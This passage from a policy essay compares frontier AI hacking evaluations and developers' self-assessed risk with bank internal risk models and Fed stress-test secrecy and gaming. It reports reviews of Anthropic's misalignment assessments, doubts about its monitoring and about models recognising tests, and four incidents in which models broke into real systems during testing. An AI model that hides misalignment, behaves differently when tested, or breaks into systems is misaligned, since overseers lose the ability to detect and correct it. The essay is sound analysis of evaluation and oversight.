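On ExploitBench, which divides an attack into 16 milestones, Anthropic measured one small part of elicitation's effect on scores. In the basic version, the model worked without interruption for up to 300 turns. In the other version, a program prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early without gaining full control. Anthropic ran each version five times on each of the 41 flaws. The table shows the average number of milestones reached.

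| Model | Basic version | With a prompt to keep trying | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 10.44 | 10.75 | 3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 11.80 | 12.61 | 7% |

These increases are small, and part of the difference between them may be chance. But they come from one automatic message, with no new tools or extra training, so they are better evidence that persistence has a small effect than that elicitation as a whole has a small effect.

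The number of attempts can have a much larger effect. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true chance of success is 10% per attempt, an evaluator who allows one attempt will miss the ability 90% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one success rises to 27% with three independent attempts and 65% with ten.

Moonshot's figure of 81% also depends on the number of attempts, since a task counted as solved if any of three succeeded. The average success rate on one attempt could lie anywhere between about 43% and 81%, assuming independent attempts. It would be 43% if every task were equally hard:

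1 − (1 − 0.43)³ ≈ 0.81

The score would be 81% if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore report very different scores if one uses three attempts and the other uses one.

People can disagree even about what an equal computing budget means. Fable 5.2 has an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. Fast mode could let the model do up to 2.5 times as much work under a time limit, but would halve the work it could do under a spending limit. AISI and CAISI limited the amount of text on the simulated network, while ExploitBench limits the number of turns. Each of these limits holds one quantity equal across developers but can still favor some of them.

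Changes to the setup can raise or lower a score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examines how scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, affects four safety measures, including bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It reports that scaffolding could increase or decrease the measured property. The study did not cover hacking or weapons, but it is a reason not to assume that a safeguard result from a simple chat will hold when the model works as an agent.

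Published comparisons between developers often mix these conditions. Maier points out that Moonshot ran Kimi at its highest reasoning setting, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code tools. Moonshot took competitors' scores partly from its own tests and partly from public leaderboards and other companies' documents. The ranking may be right, but it does not meet the standard of "same model, same result".

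### A threshold between two scores

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of the hacking tasks in its test. One developer's model completes 40% with the regulator's standard tools and 55% with the tools the developer built for it. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but only the second score triggers the requirement.

The regulator also has to allow for chance. If the test has *n* tasks and the model completes a share *p* of them, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

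1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for either score. The standard result would run from about 30% to just under 50%, which seems to put the model below the threshold. The result with the developer's tools would run from about 45% to 65%, which does not show for certain that the model is over the threshold. The regulator would need about 400 tasks to reduce the margin on the 55% score to 5 points. More tasks would not help with the standard score, because they would only give a more precise estimate of what the model can do with the wrong tools.

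One option is to keep the standard tools and lower the threshold by 15 points, to 35%. This would catch the model, but it assumes that every model gains 15 points from better tools. A model that completes 38% of the tasks with any tools would need extra safeguards even though it could never reach 50%, while one that rises from 34% to 60% with better tools would not. A correction based on the average gain is wrong for unusual models, much as a pooled model is wrong for unusual banks.

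### Identical tools or equal effort

The case for a uniform setup is that differences in scores then come from the models rather than from the testers' skill. A developer can't lower its score by choosing poor tools, and outsiders can compare one year's models with another's if the tasks remain difficult enough. Anthropic used the standard tools supplied with ExploitBench rather than its own, and warned that its results might not be comparable with scores obtained under other conditions. But a uniform setup also measures how well each model works with the chosen tools. If a developer trained its model to use an unusual set of tools, the score would understate what its customers could do with the model.

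The case for a tailored setup is that attackers can choose their tools too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that commits a company to use extra training, better prompts, teams of models and whatever tools will maximize performance, with an amount of effort that reflects the resources attackers are likely to have. The reviewers scored this part of the framework 75%, but wanted the company to specify those resources and the computing power it would use for extra training.

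Developers who do the tailoring themselves have an incentive to do it poorly. A company that spends a month improving its tools could find a dangerous ability and face a stricter rule, while a competitor that spends a day could miss the same ability and avoid the rule. The evaluator could prevent this by doing the tailoring itself, but the developer usually knows the model better.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one score for two purposes. A uniform setup is better for ranking developers, but a tailored setup is usually better for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because underestimating the danger could leave the public unprotected.

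An evaluator could test each model twice, first with standard tools and then with a setup tailored to the model. The evaluator's staff would spend the same number of days and the same amount of money improving each model's setup, with the developer's advice. The evaluator would use the standard scores in the published comparison and check the higher of each model's two scores against the threshold. Developers would still get equal treatment because the rule and the effort would be the same for all of them, even if the tools differed.

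This approach would cost more, and choosing the higher score would introduce a small upward bias. If a model completes an average of 50 out of 100 tasks with each of two setups, the higher of two independent scores will average almost 3 points too high. The evaluator could avoid this bias by choosing the best setup on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another.

### Which differences should count

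A shared test can legitimately account for a difference between developers if the difference changes the harm that someone could do with the model, the evaluator can verify it, and any other developer with the same feature gets the same adjustment. The Fed treats credit card partnerships this way. A request that fails any of these conditions is a request for special treatment, even if the developer is sincere.

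| Difference | Legitimate input | Plea for special treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | A result that assumes users will remove the safeguards | A lower score because open models also help defenders |
| Material removed from training | Whatever reduction the common tasks show | Extra credit for the effort of removing it |
| Hosted safeguards | How well they resist the evaluator's own attacks | Credit for filters that the developer plans to add |
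| Selected customers | Evidence of who has access and how the developer checks them | Trust in the developer's reputation |
| Internal use | How long staff have used the model, and for what | An exemption because the model has no customers yet |
| Tools and computing budget | Better tools that the developer gives the evaluator | A test using only the setup that the developer prefers |

Some of these pleas contain good policy arguments. Open models may well help defenders, for example by letting them check old software for flaws. A regulator that accepts this could set a higher threshold for all downloadable models, but it should not lower the hacking score of one developer's model.

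Complaints about rivals are harder to classify. Anthropic argued in June that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and Moonshot pointed to stronger closed models. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking one product achieves little. A common evaluation would let the regulator check these claims by running the same tasks on the rival models, with their safeguards in place.

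The regulator still shouldn't excuse a model just because another one scores higher. Moonshot reports that its Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the hacking tasks, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model from China, solved 85.7%. If the threshold were 80%, both models would need the same treatment. If Moonshot could escape the rule by pointing to DeepSeek, DeepSeek could point to a stronger model. When a developer shows that a rival's model is just as dangerous, the regulator can treat them equally by restricting both or neither.

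## What happens when firms measure their own risk

A regulator concerned about errors in a single model could let each firm use its own. Since 2007, bank regulators have let many of the world's largest banks calculate part of their capital requirements with their own models. Two studies, one American and one German, found that banks tended to report less risk when doing so lowered their capital requirements. Frontier AI developers have a similar motive to understate risk, but it is much harder to show whether they have done so.

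### Internal models under the Basel rules

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from major economies, writes capital standards that its members put into national law. Its first standard, in 1988, gave loans to companies a risk weight of 100%, whether the borrower was financially sound or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore earn more interest from a riskier borrower without needing more capital.

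The second standard, Basel II, let banks replace the fixed weight with one based on their own estimates. In the simpler version, the bank estimates only the PD, the borrower's chance of default within a year, and takes the other inputs from the rules. In the advanced version, it also estimates the LGD and EAD, the other two numbers in the Fed's loss formula. The Committee's equation then converts the estimates into a risk weight.

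A small reduction in a loan's estimated probability of default (PD) can substantially lower the capital a bank must hold against it. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) calculate that lowering the PD of a typical three-year loan from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts its risk weight from about 90% to 75%. A bank that must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets could then fund a $100 million loan with $7.5 million of equity instead of $9 million. Because a borrower either defaults or doesn't, the outcome of a single loan can't prove that 0.8% was too low.

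### The case for letting banks use their own models

A bank knows things about its borrowers that a reporting form leaves out. German banks' models could include judgments about a company's management and competitive position, and loan officers could override results that looked unreasonable (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, 2021). A bank can also fit an internal model to its own customers, which avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from using a single model for all banks.

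Internal models also give banks a reason to build skill at measuring risk. German supervisors would not approve a model until the bank had used it for at least three years, and the bank then had to check it every year against actual defaults. A bank that only fills in forms for the regulator's model gets less of this practice. Behn and colleagues found that approved models were better at predicting which borrowers would default than models still awaiting approval. This is partly because supervisors approved the better models first.

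### Different estimates for the same borrower

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one company together. All of them estimate the same PD, because it describes the borrower and not the bank. Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used this to compare 15 very large banks. They had quarterly reports from 2010 to 2013 on 14,870 loans, and for each loan they calculated:

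Deviation = bank's PD − median PD reported for the same loan in the same quarter

One bank's estimated probabilities of default were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. If the banks had made only random mistakes, each bank's deviations from the median would have roughly cancelled out over hundreds of loans.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default (PDs). Across whole loan portfolios, the PDs reported by thinly and well capitalized banks differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets on a typical loan by about a third.

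Plosser and Santos tested several more innocent explanations for this pattern. The same bank reported lower PDs in periods when it had less capital, so the pattern doesn't just reflect bold banks that hold little capital and sincerely believe their borrowers are safe. Incompetence wouldn't explain it either, because it would produce errors in both directions. The link with capital was just as clear among new loans that the bank itself had arranged, which it had other reasons to hold. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because banks join the loans they rate more highly than their competitors do.

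The link was weaker for borrowers that were public companies. Outsiders know more about public companies, so a bank has less discretion. The PDs of low-capital banks also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they had left out of their PDs.

The median may itself be wrong, so the study shows only which banks reported low figures relative to the others. Some of the banks were still awaiting approval of their models, so a low PD did not yet lower their capital requirements. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of bias. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes differences in banks' PDs partly to different credit models and private information. The low estimates are stronger evidence of bias because they came from the banks that most needed them.

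### German estimates and the defaults that followed

Behn and colleagues could compare banks' estimates with what happened to the borrowers. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted internal models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, usually over about five years. During those years, a bank reported probabilities of default (PDs) both for loans whose model had been approved and for loans that still had fixed risk weights. Only the first group's PDs affected the bank's capital requirement.

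The table compares the two kinds of loan at these 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. The interest rates come from a smaller sample.

| | Loans with fixed weights | Loans under the bank's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Average risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |

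The banks reported lower probabilities of default for the loans that defaulted more often. They charged higher interest rates on these loans, which suggests that they had some idea of the risk. Using actual default rates instead of the reported probabilities would have raised the capital required for the loans under internal models by about €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks, one using an approved model and one still using fixed weights. In simplified form, they estimated:

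log(PD) = company effect + bank effect + δ × M + loan characteristics + error

M is 1 if the loan is under the bank's own model and 0 if it has a fixed weight. The company effect, which can change each year, absorbs everything about the borrower that affects all its lenders. The bank effect does the same for each lender. δ measures the remaining difference associated with using the PD to set capital. For the same company in the same year, PDs were 22% to 29% lower when they counted toward the capital requirement. This lowered the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

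When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated probability of default did not significantly change. But by 2010 banks had underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues think the models performed worse because the reform changed banks' incentives. A bank can produce such a bias without falsifying anything, by choosing among defensible assumptions or by lending more to the companies its model wrongly rates as safe.

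The approved models were therefore good at ranking borrowers but underestimated the overall level of risk. This matters for any rule with a threshold, because a developer's own tests could correctly show which of its models is the most dangerous and still place all of them below the threshold.

Internal models also gave large banks an advantage, because they could afford the systems and staff that supervisors demanded. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not.

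### The floor on model-based capital

Regulators responded by limiting how much capital a bank can save with its own models. Under the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms, which countries have been phasing in, a bank's total risk-weighted assets are:

max(amount from internal models, 72.5% of the amount from standard weights)

A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights and €60 billion under its own models must use €72.5 billion, so it gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. The Committee also set a minimum probability of default of 0.05% for loans to companies and withdrew the advanced version for loans to large companies.

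The floor limits the largest reductions but does not prevent a moderate bias. A bank whose models should produce €95 billion can report €80 billion without reaching the floor. In the German data, the average risk weight under internal models was about 80% of the average for loans with fixed weights. If the two groups of loans were otherwise similar, a 72.5% floor would not have affected the average bank, even though its PDs were too low.

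The floor also makes an honest bank hold capital for risks it doesn't have if its loans really are safe enough to justify €60 billion. American law is stricter. The Dodd-Frank Act makes the ordinary requirement a minimum, so a large bank's internal models can raise its requirement but cannot lower it.

### Company-run stress tests

A bank has less to gain from reporting optimistic figures in a company-run test than under Basel II, because the result does not set its stress capital buffer. But it still wants to look strong to investors and examiners.

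Glasserman and Li cite three studies (Agarwal and colleagues; Bassett and Berrospide; Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner) that compare the Fed's results with the banks' own. These comparisons suggest that the Fed's models are more accurate for some banks than for others, but they can't easily show whether the Fed or a particular bank is right. If the Fed projects a loss of 8% on a bank's loans and the bank projects 6%, the bank may be better at collecting debts than the Fed assumes, or it may be too optimistic. No one can check either projection against actual losses unless the hypothetical recession happens.

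A regulator could still look for the pattern that Plosser and Santos found. If the banks closest to their capital requirements also had the projections furthest below the Fed's, better knowledge of their own loans would be a less convincing explanation for the gap.

Company-run tests are more useful for finding risks that the official scenario leaves out. In *Bank stress tests are too important to be left to regulators*, Gene Ludwig, who has been a regulator, a banker and an adviser to banks, writes that the strongest institutions run hundreds or thousands of scenarios. He wants supervisors to require every large bank to run its own tests, whether or not the government runs one, and wants those tests to involve senior managers and sometimes the board. He is especially concerned with unlikely events that could destroy a bank. A bank that tests itself to find such risks gains nothing from hiding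 a weakness from its own managers.

### What outsiders found in Anthropic's self-assessments

AI developers' risk assessments cover broader questions than a bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an assessment of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to be capable of causing serious harm undetected, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that other protections would probably limit the damage. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

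Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

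Even when a risk rating is correct, weak reasons for it are a problem for the next model. If the risk is low because the current model's ability is limited, the rating could become wrong as soon as ability improves, and the same methods might not reveal the error.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that it has no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

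METR reached similar verdicts on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Among other things, METR doubted that the kind of survey Anthropic had used would give accurate answers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

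That disagreement is the closest AI parallel to a bank reporting a PD that is too low, because crossing a threshold is supposed to have consequences. But a developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. It had earlier dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays this complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin, along with Amodei's reply that the company needed the flexibility. Changing a threshold can be sensible when the old one no longer fits the technology, but a bank that chooses its own PD still cannot change the equation that turns it into a capital requirement.

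Other errors came from incomplete searches rather than bad judgment. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside reviewer, it discovered that the scan had missed some tests with internet access, and it found a fourth incident among them. The omission was apparently made in good faith. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million records, which found no other incidents as serious.

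### Comparing developers with one another

Much of this evidence concerns Anthropic because the company published long self-assessments and let outsiders review them. Critics can find fewer faults in a developer that publishes less, so the number of known faults is a poor way to rank companies.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Having one assessor look at several companies is a step toward a common evaluation, but these four took part voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also allows comparisons by scoring companies' written policies, but a good policy doesn't show that a company measures its models accurately.

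Plosser and Santos looked at several banks' estimates for the same borrower, but neither comparison does the equivalent for AI. Each developer mostly tests its own models, so a low score could mean a safer model or a weaker test. To tell which, a regulator could ask every frontier developer to run its hacking evaluation on the same downloadable model and report the score. If one developer's scores were consistently far below the median, its methods would probably be too weak to rely on for its own models.

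Having developers test a competitor's model would measure their skill better than their honesty, because a company has no reason to understate its competitor's abilities. The regulator would also have to check that each developer tested its own model with the same methods and effort. And if developers knew the regulator would compare their scores, they might report whatever they expected the others to report. Plosser and Santos raise this concern about banks.

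### How far the banking evidence carries over

AI developers face similar incentives when a high result costs them money. A developer that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards, much as a bank that estimates a high probability of default on its loans has to fund them with more equity. Developers also have at least as much discretion as banks, since they choose the tools and number of attempts a model gets in testing, and often the threshold for a dangerous result. California's SB 53 largely leaves these choices to them.

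Companies do sometimes publish results that make them look worse. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its automated filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But today's arrangements are mostly voluntary, so this candor is weak evidence of how developers would behave if their own scores triggered costly rules. The German banks also reported reasonably accurate default probabilities for loans whose capital requirements did not depend on them, but their estimates were too low where the figures saved them capital.

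The banking studies are less helpful for estimating the size of any bias. If a bank had 50,000 loans, roughly the number under internal models in the German data in 2008, and estimated a 1.8% probability of default, it would expect 900 defaults. A true rate of 2.5% would produce about 1,250, and a supervisor would notice the difference within a year or two, even allowing for a recession.

Now take five developers that each put the chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, when the true figure is 1%. The probability of three years without a catastrophe at any of them is:

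Claimed risk: 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 98.5%

True risk: 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86%

A clean record is likely in both cases, so it would provide almost no evidence about a tenfold error. (The figures are invented, and the calculation treats the developers' risks as independent.) Many real claims are also too vague to check this way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She would rather outside investigators produced new evidence than audited companies' current claims.

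Narrower claims are easier to check. If a developer reports that its model exploits 20% of a set of software flaws, another tester can repeat the test with better tools, and a score of 50% would show that the first result was too low. Testers can also attack a safeguard that the developer calls reliable. Less serious incidents, such as the four break-ins, partly show how well monitoring works. The hardest claims to check are about overall risk and about models that only the developer's staff can use. In the American bank data, the link between low capital and low PDs was strongest for privately held borrowers, which outsiders knew least about.

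A regulator could adapt the Basel floor to the claims it can check. For a capability, it could use the higher of the developer's score and its own, so that the developer's tests could raise the result but never lower it. This makes sense because one successful attack is stronger evidence than many failed ones. For safeguards, the regulator could credit a developer's own evidence up to a fixed limit and require attacks by outside testers for any further credit.

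Such a floor would give developers no reason to look hard for dangerous abilities. A company that suspects its model would score 60% with better tools can choose not to run that test, and the regulator's score of 40% will remain in place. Basel II specified no penalty for banks whose models performed badly, and Plosser and Santos argue that honest reporting requires an expected punishment larger than what a bank loses by telling the truth. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than one day's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to the law's main requirements.

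## Secret tests, published tests and gaming

A regulator that runs its own test does not have to rely on firms' honesty about their risks, but it has to decide how much to tell them about the test. A firm that knows the test in detail can game it by improving its result without reducing its risk. A secret test is harder to game, but outsiders cannot check whether it is accurate.

A bank could game a stress test by moving money between two kinds of loan. Suppose the Fed's model projects losses of 4% on hotel loans and 7% on factory loans, while the bank's analysts expect 7% on hotel loans and 5% on factory loans. If the bank knows the Fed's figures, it can move $10 billion from factory loans to hotel loans. The Fed's projection of its losses then falls by $300 million, although the bank's analysts expect actual losses to rise by $200 million.

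Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". For years the Fed described its supervisory models only in broad terms. Because of this, Kupiec writes in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, independent researchers cannot verify how well the models perform. Guynn (2019) adds in *Dynamism and transparency in stress testing* that the public has a special interest in seeing what Fed officials do, because it cannot vote them out.

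### A bank that knows more than its regulator

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyze this choice as a game between one bank and one regulator. The bank can buy a safe asset or make a risky loan. It knows what the loan would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its supervisory model. The bank wants to make the loan whatever its crisis value, because other people would bear part of the damage if the bank got into trouble. The regulator wants the bank to lend only if the crisis value is high enough. The game has five steps:

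1. The regulator announces the pass mark and whether it will reveal its estimate.
2. The bank learns the loan's true crisis value, and the regulator's model produces the estimate.
3. The regulator reveals the estimate or keeps it secret, as announced.
4. The bank makes the loan or buys the safe asset.
5. The regulator runs the test. The safe asset always passes, but the loan passes only if the estimate reaches the pass mark. A bank that fails must replace the loan with the safe asset and suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

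Let *p* be the bank's chance of passing with the loan, *u* its gain if it passes and *c* its cost if it fails. The bank lends if

*pu* − (1 − *p*)*c* ≥ 0

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether it will pass, and it lends whenever it will, even if it knows the loan is bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to judge its chances from what it knows about the loan. Good loans tend to get higher estimates, so the bank makes only those good enough to be likely to pass.

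Secrecy can also deter good lending. In the invented example below, the three kinds of loan are equally common. The bank gains $10 million from any loan that passes and loses $10 million from any that fails, so it makes a loan only if the loan's chance of passing is at least 50%.

| Loan | Value to society if the bank makes it | Chance of passing a hard test | Chance of passing an easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
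| Weak | −$9 million | 20% | 40% |
| Decent | $6 million | 40% | 60% |
| Strong | $12 million | 80% | 90% |

When the hard test is secret, the bank makes only strong loans, and the average value to society is ⅓ × 0.8 × $12 million = $3.2 million. If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank makes every loan that will pass, including some weak ones, and the average is ⅓ × (0.2 × −9 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.8 × 12) = $3.4 million. Revealing the estimate is slightly better here because the secret test deters the bank from making decent loans.

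| | Estimate revealed | Estimate secret |
|---|---|---|
| Hard test | $3.4 million | $3.2 million |
| Easy test | $3.6 million | $4.8 million |

The ranking changes when the test is easy. The bank is now likely enough to pass that it makes good loans, but it still avoids weak ones if it cannot see the estimate. Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. The best secret test is therefore lenient enough that a bank with a good loan will risk making it.

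### One pass mark for unlike banks

That result depends on the regulator setting a pass mark to suit each bank. Leitner and Williams also show that full disclosure can be better when the regulator must use the same pass mark for banks with different costs of failure.

In an extreme version of the example, half the banks do not mind failing the test and the other half would do almost anything to avoid it. Under a secret easy test, the first half try to make every loan, so their average value to society is $3.6 million, the same as with disclosure. The second half never lend, because even a strong loan has a 10% chance of failing the test. The overall average is therefore $1.8 million. Revealing the estimate would raise it to $3.6 million, because the second half would make loans they knew would pass.

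Real banks differ in how much a surprise in the Federal Reserve's models could hurt them. A surprise would probably matter little to a bank that expects its stress capital buffer to be at the 2.5% floor, but a bank above the floor could need billions of dollars more in equity. A common evaluation of AI would have the same problem if failure meant a short delay for one developer and the loss of its only product for another.

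The regulator can also reveal part of what it knows. If failure costs the bank only $4 million, a secret easy test no longer deters it from making weak loans, and the average value to society falls to $3.6 million. A secret hard test deters those loans and raises the average to $4.0 million, but it also rejects more good loans. The regulator can raise the average to $4.2 million by keeping the easy pass mark and telling the bank only whether the estimate would pass the hard test. If it would not, the bank knows that it is more likely to fail and drops its weak loans.

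In the version published in 2023, Leitner and Williams conclude that such partial disclosure can be best when banks are very willing to take risks or when capital shortfalls are not very costly. Partial disclosure also requires the regulator to keep its word. After seeing an estimate, the regulator would be tempted to always give the discouraging message to make the bank more cautious, and banks would then stop believing the message.

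### Secret models with predictable results

The theory covers a single test, but the Fed repeats its test every year and publishes its results. Banks can learn from the results even if they never see the equations.

Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the 2013 and 2014 tests. For banks that took both, projected losses were almost perfectly correlated across the two years. Losses under the different scenarios of the 2014 test were also highly correlated. Glasserman and Tangirala concluded that the tests had become more predictable and arguably less informative, and suggested using more varied scenarios.

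Their finding does not mean that a bank could predict its capital requirement. For example, three banks might have projected losses of $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion one year and $6.5 billion, $13 billion and $26 billion the next. The correlation between the two years is perfect, but every bank's projected loss has risen by 30%. Revenue also affects the stress capital buffer. This helps explain how Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, could complain of large and unpredictable changes in banks' results (Bowman 2024, *The Future of Stress Testing and the Stress Capital Buffer Framework*).

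A bank that can predict its total doesn't necessarily know how to game the test. For that, it has to know how the projection would respond to a change in its loans, and much of the correlation could arise because banks' loans change slowly. Secrecy still hides some of what a bank would need to know, but it protects the Fed less than it would if each year's test were unfamiliar.

### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

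The United States tried a published stress test before the 2008 crisis. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, set part of their capital requirements using a stress test whose model it had published as a regulation. Both companies were still passing the test a few months before September 2008, when the government had to take control of them.

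Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, studied the part of the model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found that the regulator never updated its equations or parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing, and that the assumed fall in house prices was too mild. Each problem made the test substantially underestimate losses.

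Neither problem required the companies to game the model, so the case is better evidence that a published model can become outdated than that firms will exploit it. The regulator could still change the model after publishing it, but because the model was part of a regulation, changing it required another rulemaking. A secret model could also have assumed too small a fall in house prices. Publication allows outsiders to point out such errors, but in this case that was not enough to get them fixed.

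### Barr's warning and Bowman's answer

Fed governor Michael Barr drew on this history in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). He feared that public comment would slow every change to the Fed's models, causing them to ossify while banks kept inventing new products. He compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance".

His best evidence of gaming was the "macro hedge". In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the stress test. The contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. But as a real recession began, a bank would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive cost. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem.

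The macro hedges show that banks gamed the stress tests even though the Fed's models were confidential at the time. Banks needed to know only what kind of recession the Fed would assume, and the Fed published its scenarios.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also predicted a "one-way ratchet", in which banks would object where the models overstated losses and stay quiet where they understated them. Suppose a model's loss estimates are one percentage point too high for half of all loans and one point too low for the other half, so that it is right on average. If the Fed corrects only the errors that banks report, the model will underestimate average losses by half a point. Barr noted that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. If disclosure turned out to be a mistake, the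 Fed could not undo it without substantially changing its models.

Bowman had answered the gaming objection a year earlier, in her 2024 speech. She thought it wrongly assumed that the test would stay the same. She argued that the Fed could watch how banks used the new information and change the test if it found gaming, with ordinary supervision as a backstop. Randal Quarles, a former vice chair for supervision, made a similar argument in 2018, saying that examiners could monitor banks' portfolios for transactions designed only to improve their test results (Hintze 2026, *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*).

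Bowman, who was vice chair for supervision by October 2025, argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that public feedback would make the models more reliable and that banks would understand their requirements better. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, went further and called concerns about gaming "misplaced or significantly overstated".

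Bowman's plan depends on the Fed changing its models quickly, which Barr doubted it could do. If banks find a weakness in January and the Fed needs a year of notice and comment to fix it, banks can exploit it in the meantime. Examiners could act sooner, as they did with macro hedges, but they would have to distinguish gaming from ordinary business, which is hard because a bank that moves from factory loans to hotel loans can usually give a commercial reason.

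Bowman and Barr also disagree about the extra capital that banks hold because they cannot predict their test results. Bowman sees it as a drawback, because banks could otherwise lend more with the same equity, while Barr sees it as protection. Hintze reports that S&P Global, a credit rating company, thought the Fed's changes could let banks operate closer to their minimum requirements, but expected no material harm as long as the tests did not become weaker.

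Barr proposed separating the stress test from capital requirements. The Fed would set buffers by regulation, at levels high enough to keep total capital from falling, and use the stress test to inform supervision. A bank would then gain less by gaming the test, and the Fed would be freer to change it or run several scenarios. But banks with similar businesses and very different risks could get the same buffer.

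The Fed rejected this approach in September 2026, when it voted 6 to 1 to seek comment on scenarios and models each year, as Campbell reported. Barr dissented. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reported that two provisions of the new framework came from public comments, so commenters had some influence. It is too early to tell whether comments will make the models more accurate. According to 鲍, banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count. Hedging against just one shock would therefore be less useful.

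### Test questions in training data

An AI developer can train its model on the test itself. The training text, much of it from the internet, may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident.

If a model can truly solve 50% of a set of tasks but has memorized the answers to 20% of them, its score will be

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60%

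One way to detect contamination is to test models on new questions of the same difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this for a popular set of school math problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many of the most capable models showed little difference. Possible contamination is therefore a good reason to check a score, but not enough reason to assume the score is wrong.

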